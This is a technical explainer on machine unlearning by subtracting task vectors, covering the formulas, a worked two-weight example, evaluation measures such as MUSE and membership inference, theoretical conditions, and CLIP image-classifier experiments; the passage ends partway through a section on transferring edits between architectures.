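# Machine unlearning by subtracting task vectors: how it works and what tests show

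## What task vector negation is and how unlearning is judged

Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo the influence of part of a model's training data, called the forget set, after training has ended. The rest of the training data is the retain set. An unlearning method starts from the original model, trained on both sets, and tries to produce something close to a model trained only on the retain set. Task vector negation is among the simplest such methods. An engineer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set to strengthen what it learned from that data, measures how much each of the copy's internal numbers changed, and then shifts the original model's numbers in the opposite direction. It is much easier to establish whether this changes the model's answers than whether it removes the knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it.

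### Why a model might have to forget

Some of the pressure for unlearning comes from privacy law and copyright. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data when, for example, they withdraw consent. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) interpret such rules as implying a need for models that can forget. In a copyright case, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles as training data.

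Removing dangerous knowledge is a different problem from deleting a particular document. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions biology assistants that could help someone overcome the obstacles to making a biological weapon. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) observes that the aim with a generative model is often to remove a kind of output, whatever prompt leads to it, and that a developer can build a forget set from examples the model never trained on. It is then unclear which documents the model should have been trained without.

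The ideal response to a deletion request is to remove the forget set and train a new model on the remaining data, so that the deleted data has no influence on the retrained model. Ren and colleagues define the formal goal of unlearning as finding, among the models a method can reach, the one whose output distribution is closest to the retrained model's. Training a large language model even once is expensive, and deletion requests keep coming. Developers can't always wait to handle several requests with one retraining run. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unlearning on Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart when the developer has 30 days to satisfy each request. The first deadline passes before the second request arrives, so the developer can't retrain once for both.

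Researchers who need a retrained model for comparison make one by working at a small scale. For the news articles, Lee and colleagues start from LLaMA-2 7B, a language model that Meta released before the articles appeared, so this base model was trained on neither the forget set nor the retain set. They train one copy on both sets to get the original model, and another on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. This is a sensible way to save compute, but it means that the original model learned the material to forget in the last few passes of training. Material learned during pretraining, the long first phase on a huge general corpus, may behave differently.

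The retrained model is also the baseline for a strict definition of removal and suppression, terms that the literature uses loosely. Knowledge has been removed if it is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from a model that never saw the data. It has been suppressed if the model no longer expresses it but the weights still make it easy to recover, for instance through relearning, a brief period of further training that restores the forgotten material. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of the two their designers intend, and they count task vector negation as removal because it changes the model's weights. They caution that intention is weak evidence of effect, since several methods designed for removal appear, on recent evidence, to suppress. They also suggest that data protection law may call for removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.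 That last point seems right for a model behind a company's interface but doubtful for one whose weights anyone can download and train further.

### The vector and the subtraction

A neural network's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so as to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training examples. Fine-tuning is more training of the same sort, on a smaller and more specific body of data. Write θ for the full list of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector as the difference between a model after fine-tuning and the same model before it:

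τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the weights of the pretrained model and θ_ft for its weights after fine-tuning on some task. The subtraction runs weight by weight, so τ has exactly as many entries as the model has weights. Negation subtracts the vector from a model, usually after multiplying it by a coefficient λ:

θ_new = θ − λτ

Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, so its entry in the task vector is 0.03. If that weight is 0.50 in the model being edited, negation with λ = 1 lowers it to 0.47, and with λ = 0.5 to 0.485. Adding the vector to the pretrained model with λ = 1 would give back the fine-tuned model. Negation extrapolates in the opposite direction, continuing the straight line from the fine-tuned model past the pretrained one. The hope is that if adding the vector makes the model better at a task, subtracting it will make the model worse at that task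 and leave everything else roughly unchanged.

In practice the work goes as follows.

1. Copy the model, and keep the untouched weights, because the subtraction needs them.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the forget set with the ordinary training loss. Nothing at this stage looks like forgetting. Lee and colleagues, for example, run ten passes over the forget set.
3. Subtract the starting weights from the copy's weights to get the task vector, then subtract λ times that vector from the model that is supposed to forget. This step is plain arithmetic, with no training and no data, and the edited model costs no more to run than the old one.
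4. Choose λ. The engineer makes edited models with several values and compares them on validation data, examples held back for the purpose. A small coefficient may leave the forget set intact, and a large one may damage abilities that the model should keep.

Ilharco and colleagues tune the coefficient λ on held-out validation sets. The main formula in MUSE has no coefficient, but its appendix lists a strength parameter, α, set to 2⁹ (512) for both the books and the news, and does not show where α enters the formula. Lee and colleagues chose this value by comparing each edited model's performance on the retain set with the retrained model's. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a developer facing a real deletion request has no retrained model to compare with, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining.

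### Three edits under one name

Papers use "task vector" for at least three different unlearning edits. The edits differ in which model is fine-tuned and which model the vector is subtracted from.

Ilharco and colleagues measure the vector from the pretrained model and subtract it from that same model:

θ_new = θ_pre − λ(θ_ft − θ_pre)

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used negation to weaken an ability or a habit. Its image experiments tried to make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, worse at tasks such as reading digits or classifying traffic signs. The method's first language-model test targeted toxic text. These experiments had no list of training examples to delete and no retrained model to compare against. Success meant a worse score on the target task and a nearly unchanged score on a control task.

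Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to the deletion of data. Their starting point is the original model, which has already trained on the forget set. They fine-tune it on the forget set again until it overfits, that is, until it fits those particular examples too closely, and they call the result the reinforced model. Then they subtract the change:

θ_new = θ_original − (θ_reinforced − θ_original)

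The vector in this case records what more study adds to a model that already knows the text.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, go back to the base model, the one that has seen neither set. Fine-tuning it on the forget set alone gives a forget-only model, and they subtract that change from the original model:

θ_new = θ_original − (θ_forget-only − θ_base)

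Cai and colleagues therefore compute the vector at one point in weight space and apply it at another. They say they depart from MUSE here because the base model gives a purer record of the forget set. This requires access to the base model, which someone who received only the original model may not have. (Their "Origin model" is the base model, and their "full model" is what other papers call the target or original model.) The formula above, with λ fixed at 1, is their baseline. Their proposed method gives every weight its own coefficient, so its results are not results for plain negation.

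The difference matters because training may change a model's weights differently when the model is learning a text for the first time than when it trains again on a text it has already learned. Short descriptions of the method often obscure this difference. *Unmerge* (2026) describes recent task-vector unlearning as fine-tuning on the forget set and negating the resulting weight change, which fits both the MUSE edit and the forget-only edit. Ren and colleagues give only the formula that starts and ends at the pretrained model. A row labelled "task vector" in a results table could therefore refer to any of the three edits, and results for different edits cannot be compared directly.

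### Negating an adapter

Many engineers no longer fine-tune all of a model's weights. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the large weight matrices and train a small add-on, called an adapter, beside some of them. The frozen matrix turns an input x into an output h, and the adapter adds BAx to h, where A and B are two thin matrices that hold few numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out that flipping the sign of every adapter weight changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) equals BA. They instead flip the sign of B alone and scale the result with a coefficient between 0 and 1. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) avoids the problem by working on the product BA as a whole. Ren and colleagues object to LoRA unlearning in general, arguing that a frozen base model cannot have lost anything. This objection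 holds as long as the adapter remains a separate part that can be removed. Once an engineer merges the negated adapter into the frozen matrices, the edit is a change of weights like any other, though a restricted one.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Negation is usually compared with two other methods. One is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase the ordinary loss, so each step makes it worse at predicting the forget set. Negation instead trains a copy of the model in the normal direction and reverses the resulting weight change afterwards. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that it soon makes a language model produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

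Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each forget-set example as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Each example affects training less as the model unlearns it. In their analysis, the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. Unlike negation, however, NPO still trains the model directly against the forget set.

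*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a proof that the task vector method converges where gradient ascent does not, and takes this as a sign that negation does less damage. This is limited reassurance, because even if fine-tuning settles on a well-behaved vector, subtracting it with a large enough coefficient can still wreck the model.

### What the tests measure

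Forgetting is the most obvious thing to test. For an image classifier, counting correct answers on the target images may be enough. Text needs more than one test, because a model can lose the wording of a passage and keep the facts, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the true one. They also ask questions whose answers appear in the forget set and compare the model's replies with those answers. They report both comparisons on a scale from 0 to 100 using ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between two texts. Liu and colleagues would also test prompts that were not used in the unlearning, because they consider it insufficient for a model to forget only the exact questions in the forget set.

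Utility is the model's performance on everything it is not meant to forget. Lee and colleagues measure it with questions about the retain set. Others use general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, or a control task unrelated to the target, as Ilharco and colleagues do. A measure of forgetting means little without a measure of utility, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question is useless even though, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues remark, it has in a sense forgotten the forget set perfectly.

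The most demanding test of unlearning is how close the unlearned model comes to a model retrained without the forget set. The target score for forgetting is therefore the retrained model's score rather than zero. On the news articles in MUSE, the retrained model scores 20.8 for continuing passages and 33.1 for answering questions, compared with 58.4 and 63.9 for the original model. It scores above zero partly because two news stories on the same subject share words, and because some answers can be guessed from the question and general knowledge. An unlearned model that scores 0 on both tests is further from the retrained model than one that scores 20 and 33.

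The main measure in TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies used repeatedly in this literature, is forget quality, the result of a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models respond differently to the forget set. Cai and colleagues report it as a logarithm, so a perfect match scores 0 and worse matches have more negative scores.

Another way to detect a difference is membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. The usual clue is the loss: a model tends to predict text it has trained on unusually well. Lee and colleagues run such a test on the forget set and on similar text that no model in the experiment has seen, and record how well it tells them apart. On their scale 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Values near 0 mean that the forget set looks far more familiar to the model than fresh text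 does, and values near 1 mean that it looks far stranger. They then compare the unlearned model's value with the retrained model's:

privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

The value just described is usually called the AUC, or area under the curve. Leakage compares a model's AUC with the retrained model's rather than with 0.5, because forget-set text and fresh text can differ for reasons unrelated to training. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 and the original model's is close to 0, a leakage of −99.8%. Lee and colleagues accept leakage between −5% and 5%.

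A strongly negative figure indicates under-unlearning, meaning that the forget set still looks more like training data to the model than it does to the retrained model. A strongly positive figure indicates over-unlearning, meaning that the forget set looks even less like training data than text the model was never trained on. Over-unlearning also leaks information, though it is easy to mistake for thorough unlearning. If a hospital's diagnostic model has an abnormally high loss on one patient's record, an outsider can infer that the record was once in the training data and that the patient probably had the disease.

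## Theory: when subtraction should work and when it should fail

If a model's outputs changed in proportion to changes in its weights, subtracting a task vector would exactly reverse the effect of fine-tuning. Neural networks do not work that way in general, but a small enough change to their weights has a nearly proportional effect on their outputs. The theoretical case for negation starts from this approximation.

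### The first-order argument

Write f(x; θ) for a model's output on an input x, for example the score it gives to the right answer. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the output rises as that weight rises. For a small change δ in the weights,

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + δ · ∇f(x; θ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Subtracting λτ therefore changes the output on x by about −λτ · ∇f(x; θ). If fine-tuning raised the score of a forget-set answer by 3, subtraction with λ = 1 should lower it by about 3. An input from the retain set keeps its old output as long as

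τ · ∇f(x; θ) = 0

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, require this of every input from a different task. Whether it holds depends on the data. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights along the gradients of the training examples. If those gradients stay roughly constant during fine-tuning, the task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients of the forget-set examples. It then has no effect on a retain input whose gradient is at right angles to all of them. In that case, the forget and retain data correspond to separate directions in weight space, and subtraction affects only the forget data.

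There is some indirect evidence for separate directions. Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from CLIP, an image-and-text model, and found that most pairs were close to perpendicular. The largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. But this evidence is not enough for the argument, because a task vector sums over many examples. Two vectors can be perpendicular even when their individual examples overlap, if those overlaps cancel.

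One reason the argument can fail is curvature, the part of the change that grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose that 2 of the 3 points gained in fine-tuning came from the proportional effect and 1 from curvature. Reversing the direction turns the 2 into −2, but curvature still adds 1 because squaring removes the sign change. The score therefore falls by 1 instead of 3. If the coefficient is doubled, the proportional part becomes −4 and the curvature part becomes +4, so the score does not change. The forget-only edit has a further difficulty, because the gradients may differ between the base model and the original model.

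The argument also fails when the forget and retain data share directions, or when training on both sets together does not produce the sum of their separate task vectors. These two problems are closely related and occur even in a model with no curvature.

### A worked example

Take a model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), whose output on an input x is w · x. The weights start at (0, 0). The forget input is (1, 0), the retain input is (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 1. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error.

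The jointly trained weights must satisfy w₁ = 1 and 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, so the original model is (1, 0.5). Training on the forget input alone moves the weights only in the direction (1, 0), and they stop at (1, 0), which is the forget-only vector. Training on the retain input alone moves them only in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and they stop at (0.6, 0.8), which is the retrained model.

| Model | Weights | Output on forget input | Output on retain input |
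|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Negation, λ = 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Negation, λ = 0.4 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.76 |

The retrained model outputs 0.6 on the forget input, which it has never seen, because that input resembles one it was trained on. Full subtraction lowers this output to 0, which is over-unlearning, and also ruins the retain output. Tuning λ to 0.4 matches the retrained model on the forget input but still leaves the retain output at 0.76.

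No value of λ does better on both counts. Turning the original model into the retrained one requires subtracting (0.4, −0.3), a vector at right angles to the retain input. The forget-only vector points in a different direction, and its second entry is zero, so subtracting it cannot raise the second weight from 0.5 to 0.8, even with a separate coefficient for each weight, as in the method of Cai and colleagues. The value 0.5 still reflects the forget input, since training on the retain input alone would have produced 0.8. Fitting the forget input again after full subtraction takes the weights from (0, 0.5) back to (1, 0.5), the original model.

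The damage depends on the overlap between the two inputs, c, which is their dot product and equals 0.6 here. For any two inputs of length 1, subtraction leaves an output of 1 − λ on the forget input and 1 − λc on the retain input, while the retrained model outputs c and 1, respectively. Matching the retrained model on the forget input requires λ = 1 − c, which lowers the output on the retain input by c(1 − c). This drop is largest at c = 0.5, halfway between unrelated inputs (c = 0) and identical ones (c = 1).

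If the retain input is (0, 1) instead, the overlap is zero and subtraction works. Joint training gives (1, 1), the forget-only vector is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), which is exactly the retrained model.

Subtraction fails in the original example because joint training does not produce the sum of the forget-only and retain-only vectors. That sum is (1.6, 0.8), which gives 1.6 on both inputs and so overshoots. Joint training stops earlier because progress on one input is also progress on the other. If the original model had been the sum, subtracting the forget-only vector (1, 0) would have left (0.6, 0.8), exactly the retrained model, even though the inputs overlap. The same is true of any network, however nonlinear, because adding a vector to the weights and then subtracting it restores the original weights. Real training runs mix the forget and retain data, so a developer who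 receives a deletion request does not have such a sum.

### Training again on what the model already knows

The reinforced-model version of negation, in which the engineer fine-tunes the original model on the forget set a second time, fails differently in this example. The original model (1, 0.5) already outputs 1 on the forget input, so its error is zero. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so it is also zero, and further training does not change the weights. The task vector is therefore (0, 0), and the model forgets nothing, whatever the coefficient.

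Classifiers and language models normally train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as p rises but never reaches zero. At p = 0.99 it is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5.

A two-class model with a single input of length 1 shows how much this matters. Under gradient descent with very small steps, training from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 raises the score from 0 to about 4.6. Training for the same length of time again raises it by only 0.7. The second vector points in the same direction as the first but is much shorter, so λ would have to be about 6.5 to undo the original learning. With cross-entropy, the vector therefore shrinks but does not vanish, and in this simple case a large λ can make up for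 it.

A language model is a harder case. It predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to how badly the model predicts it, so memorised tokens contribute least. The reinforced vector therefore mostly reflects what the model had not yet learned about the forget set, which is close to the opposite of what the engineer wants to subtract. A large coefficient lengthens the vector but cannot correct its direction, and it also magnifies the effects of curvature and any effect on the retain set. Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients into steps of ordinary size, so the vector may not be short, but its direction still comes from the remaining errors.

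How badly this affects a real model depends on how well it had learned the forget set. The original model in MUSE had not memorised the news passages perfectly, so its reinforced vector was not zero. But that vector may have been made largely of leftovers, which could partly explain why negation had so little effect in that benchmark. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) describes the same edit for image classifiers. The argument should apply more strongly there, since a classifier often fits nearly all its training images.

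Kim and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate. With CLIP, accuracy on the forget set after negation varied by up to 15 percentage points across settings. In the two-weight example, every sensible learning rate leads to the same vector, (1, 0). In a large network, the forget set evidently does not determine a unique vector, and part of what the engineer subtracts comes from the particular training run.

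### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out precisely what a model must satisfy for task vectors not to interfere with each other. They consider several tasks whose sets of possible inputs do not overlap. A model has the task arithmetic property around its pretrained weights θ₀ if, for a given range of coefficients,

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + λ_tτ_t) when x belongs to task t

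and the output is still f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. A negative coefficient here means subtraction. In other words, each vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task and nowhere else.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this by weight disentanglement. A model is disentangled if its output is a sum of parts, one for each task, where each part responds only to its own task vector and is zero for inputs outside its task. The parts can be nonlinear in the weights. But as the researchers point out, disentanglement is equivalent to the task arithmetic property. It restates the desired result in a form that is easier to study and does not explain why any particular network has that property.

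The property guarantees that subtracting a task's vector will not disturb the other tasks, but not that it will make the model worse at the target task, let alone make it match a model retrained without that task's data.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on eight image tasks and found that fine-tuning did not stay in the linear regime, where the weights change so little that the first-order formula is accurate. This contradicted a popular explanation for the success of task vectors. They applied ordinary task vectors to a linearised model, which outputs the right-hand side of the first-order formula instead of the network's real output. Accuracy on the individual tasks was much lower than in the real network.

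They then compared negation in both kinds of model. In each case they chose the coefficient that most reduced accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition benchmark. Only the second row of this table shows plain negation.

| Average accuracy on the target tasks | Smallest model (ViT-B/32) | Middle model (ViT-B/16) | Largest model (ViT-L/14) |
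|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then negation | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary vector in a linearised model | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning and negation in a linearised model | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

Linearised models forgot more for a similar loss of ImageNet accuracy, but they take roughly two to three times as long to run.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the difference to disentanglement. They measured it by adding two task vectors to the model at once and counting how often its predictions on each task differed from those it made with that task's vector alone. Ordinary CLIP showed little interference close to the pretrained weights and much more once both coefficients went above 1. Linearised models and larger models had wider regions of low interference. These results support using small coefficients and suggest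 that the very large ones a shrunken reinforced vector would need could cause interference.

Linearity is not sufficient, since negation fails even in the two-weight model, which is perfectly linear. A linearised network can represent functions only as combinations of certain basic patterns, its eigenfunctions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that the task arithmetic property holds if each task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own inputs. This localisation is also necessary if the eigenfunctions are independent of one another within each task's inputs, so that they cannot cancel out there. For inputs spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of some standard untrained networks are waves that extend all the way round, so no task can have its own eigenfunctions and task arithmetic is impossible.

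Pretraining appears to provide this separation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest network from random weights, it learned the individual tasks to an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about what an untrained network scores.

It is still unclear why pretraining has this effect. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) fairly objects that disentanglement describes an ideal outcome without giving its cause. It reports a proof that another property is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular. Because that property is too abstract to enforce directly, the paper proposes encouraging perpendicular weight vectors during training. Iurada and colleagues instead fine-tune only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive, because enforcing their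 condition directly would require data from every other task. Both methods change the fine-tuning stage, so any success they have does not show that plain negation works.

### Irrelevant, aligned and contradictory tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results for a very small transformer that is not linearised. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and this one has one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a sequence of tokens. The answer is yes if a particular token pattern appears more often than its opposite, and no if it appears less often. All other tokens are irrelevant. The network starts with weights close to zero and trains on the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example the network gets right by a sufficient margin.

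What matters is the overlap between the patterns of the two tasks, the same quantity as c in the worked example. Tasks are irrelevant to each other if the overlap is zero, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. Written with a minus sign for subtraction, the edited model in the theorem is

θ_new = θ_base + τ_retain − λτ_forget

Li and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the loss on the retained task stays small and the loss on the forgotten task is at least some constant.

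For irrelevant tasks, they prove that subtraction succeeds for any λ of zero or more, with an error on the retained task that grows slowly as λ increases. For contradictory tasks, it succeeds for coefficients up to the order of 1/c², though they state the lower end of the range inconsistently. For aligned tasks, their theorem covers only leaving the forget vector out or adding a little of it, and only when the overlap is not too large. It does not cover any positive amount of subtraction. The proof for the aligned case also shows that subtraction damages the retained task roughly in proportion to λc, as in the two-weight model.

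With λ = 0, the model in the theorem is the base model plus the retain vector. It never trained on the forget task, so it is already the retrained model. Judged by closeness to retraining, λ = 0 is therefore perfect in all three cases, and every other value is at best unnecessary. Li and colleagues prove that subtraction can keep a model bad at a task it never learned, or make it even worse at it. That is relevant to suppressing an ability, but it has little bearing on deletion requests, where the original model comes from joint training.

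Their image experiment has the same structure. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network to tell odd digits from even ones, with each digit coloured red or green. They controlled how the two tasks were related by changing how well colour predicted the answer in each dataset. They then looked for the coefficient that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the task to keep and the task to forget.

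| Relation between tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on task to keep | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

A model that never trained on the second dataset scores 90.5% on it, so that is the correct target for deletion, and the aligned result is not a failure to forget. The 5.0% is also misleading. Guessing would get half the answers right, so a model that is wrong 95% of the time has not lost the information, and anyone could recover the right answers by reversing its replies. The model is probably applying the colour rule from the first dataset, where red and green have the opposite meaning.

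Li and colleagues' language experiment comes much closer to a deletion request. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They computed a forget-only vector for the first Harry Potter book and subtracted it from the jointly trained model. At λ = 1, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, but also by 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*, both of which the model was supposed to keep.

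The larger Phi-3-small, edited through LoRA adapters, showed a similar pattern. Its score fell by 56% on the first Harry Potter book and by 21% on *Pride and Prejudice*. Li and colleagues report a 52% fall on the second Harry Potter book, but the scores they give work out to 42%. They had estimated the first book's similarity to the second at 0.50 and to Austen's novel at 0.24, so the score fell more on the more similar book, as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the prediction about collateral damage, but it cannot establish how much the model should have forgotten because they did not train a comparison model without the first book.

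Li and colleagues also prove that their results hold when a much simpler, rank-one matrix replaces the change in each weight matrix. This gives some support to negating LoRA adapters, which are low-rank by design. Rank one is enough in the proof because each task has only one pattern to learn. A book has many more, so unlearning one may require a higher rank.

### From toy tasks to single facts

These theorems cover networks that differ considerably from large language models. The propositions of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues apply to linearised networks, and their own experiments show that CLIP does not behave like one during fine-tuning. For ordinary networks, they report measurements instead of proofs. Their language measurements cover one small model, T5-Base, and one pair of very different tasks, judging film reviews and answering questions. Li and colleagues prove a result for a nonlinear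 network, but its starting weights encode almost nothing. A pretrained language model already holds a great deal of knowledge that both the forget set and the retain set depend on, which the theorem does not account for.

The assumption of separate inputs is also doubtful when the forget set is a handful of documents. A model may process two different news articles with largely the same weights, even if one is in the forget set and the other is in the retain set. *Unmerge* gives bounds based on the relevant quantity, which is how much the directions used by different data overlap, but these bounds are useful only if the overlap is small.

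Single facts are even harder to subtract. A forget set might contain a few sentences about where a private individual was born. Fine-tuning on them strengthens the link between the person and the town, but it probably also makes the town a more likely answer in general and raises the probability of biographical sentences with that wording. Subtraction reverses all three effects at once. The model may need the town's name and the sentence form for thousands of other people, so the gradients for facts about those people are unlikely to be at right angles to the task vector. A fact also has no clear boundary as a task, because a question in another language, or one that identifies the person through a relative, may draw on the same knowledge without resembling anything in the forget set.

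A developer could check part of this before editing by computing τ · ∇f(x; θ) for a sample of retain-set inputs. Large values would predict damage, but small values would not rule it out, because the calculation ignores curvature. It also would not show that the fact is gone. None of these theorems proves that negation brings a jointly trained network close to the retrained model. They also do not limit how quickly further training could restore the fact, so they do not establish whether it was removed or only suppressed.

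## Experiments on image classifiers

Negation is easiest to test on image classifiers. Accuracy on the target images directly measures forgetting, and a small classifier takes little enough compute to retrain that researchers can compare the edited model with the ideal, a model retrained without the target data. The first experiments, on CLIP, did not include this comparison.

### The CLIP experiments of 2022

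CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each possible answer and picking the closest, so it can attempt datasets it wasn't specifically trained on. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP separately on each of eight such datasets, including images of car models, textures, traffic signs and satellite views. After subtracting each task vector, they measured accuracy on the matching dataset and on ImageNet, their control task.

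The two comparison methods were gradient ascent on the target data and adding a random vector whose magnitude matched the task vector's in every layer. The random vector shows the effect of a shift of that size in an arbitrary direction. The target columns below are averages over the eight datasets.

| Edit | Smallest model: targets | Smallest model: ImageNet | Largest model: targets | Largest model: ImageNet |
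|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 48.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the target | 90.2% | 48.2% | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 45.7% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Negation | 24.0% | 60.9% | 19.0% | 72.9% |

Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy the most, but it ruined the model. On the largest model, a random vector of the same size as the task vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, the same as negation, but it lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. So the direction of the task vector matters for forgetting, and the loss of ImageNet accuracy was about what any shift of that size would have caused.

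The small loss on ImageNet was partly a condition of the experiment, which makes it less impressive. Kim and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, describe its rule for choosing λ as keeping at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on the control task. The experiment measured how far target accuracy falls within that limit. The largest model still scored 19.0% on the eight target datasets, where random guessing would average about 5%.

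Fine-tuning, which moves the weights in the opposite direction from negation, also lowered ImageNet accuracy. On the smallest model, accuracy fell by 15.2 points after fine-tuning and 2.5 points after negation. If the task vector's effect on the control task were purely proportional, a drop in one direction would have meant a gain in the other. A drop in both directions is what one would expect from curvature.

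Ilharco and colleagues did not try to recover the lost abilities in these main experiments, so an accuracy of 19.0% could mean that the abilities were either removed or just suppressed.

### Combining several vectors

How well plain negation works depends on how the engineer fine-tunes the model. Engineers usually fine-tune many candidate models, try about 20 coefficients on each and keep only the best. Kim and colleagues propose NegMerge, which uses all the candidates instead.

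1. Fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model on the forget set, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compute a task vector from each copy.
2. For each weight, check whether every vector moves it in the same direction. If so, take the average. If even one vector disagrees, set the entry to zero.
3. Choose a coefficient and subtract the merged vector as usual.

For example, entries of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.02, while entries of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 become 0. With 30 vectors, fewer than 10% of the entries remain nonzero.

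The gains on CLIP are consistent but modest. With the best single vector that Kim and colleagues found in their search, average target accuracy was 23.6%, 20.6% and 19.2% on the three model sizes. NegMerge lowered these figures to 20.8%, 19.2% and 17.3% and kept ImageNet accuracy within about half a point of plain negation's. Averaging the vectors without checking signs gave 22.5%, 21.5% and 18.1%, so the sign check accounts for part of the improvement.

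The researchers conjecture that consistent entries reflect the forget set, while conflicting entries mostly reflect the training settings. To test this, they subtracted only the conflicting entries, which lowered the smallest CLIP model's accuracy on the dataset of car models from 59.6% to 40.2%. Subtracting only the consistent entries lowered it further, to 27.4%. The conflicting entries therefore have a smaller effect, but removing them still lowered accuracy by about 19 points, so they cannot be just noise.

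Merging helped much less than the linearised fine-tuning of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues tested that method, a single vector reduced the smallest model's target accuracy to 8.9%.

### The rising cost of forgetting more

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured how damage to other abilities grows as an edit gets stronger. They could not use ordinary negation, which subtracts a weight vector, because they wanted to transfer edits between models with different architectures, whose weights do not correspond.

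One method starts by fine-tuning a source model on a task and recording how this changes the similarity between a set of images and the names of the task's classes. It then finds a matrix A that would produce the same changes in the target model when applied to its image embedding, the list of numbers that represents an image in the model. Negation replaces the embedding f with f − λAf. In most of the models, this amounts to multiplying the last layer of the image encoder by (I − λA), where I is the identity matrix. The edit therefore imitates a change in behaviour without changing any earlier layers.

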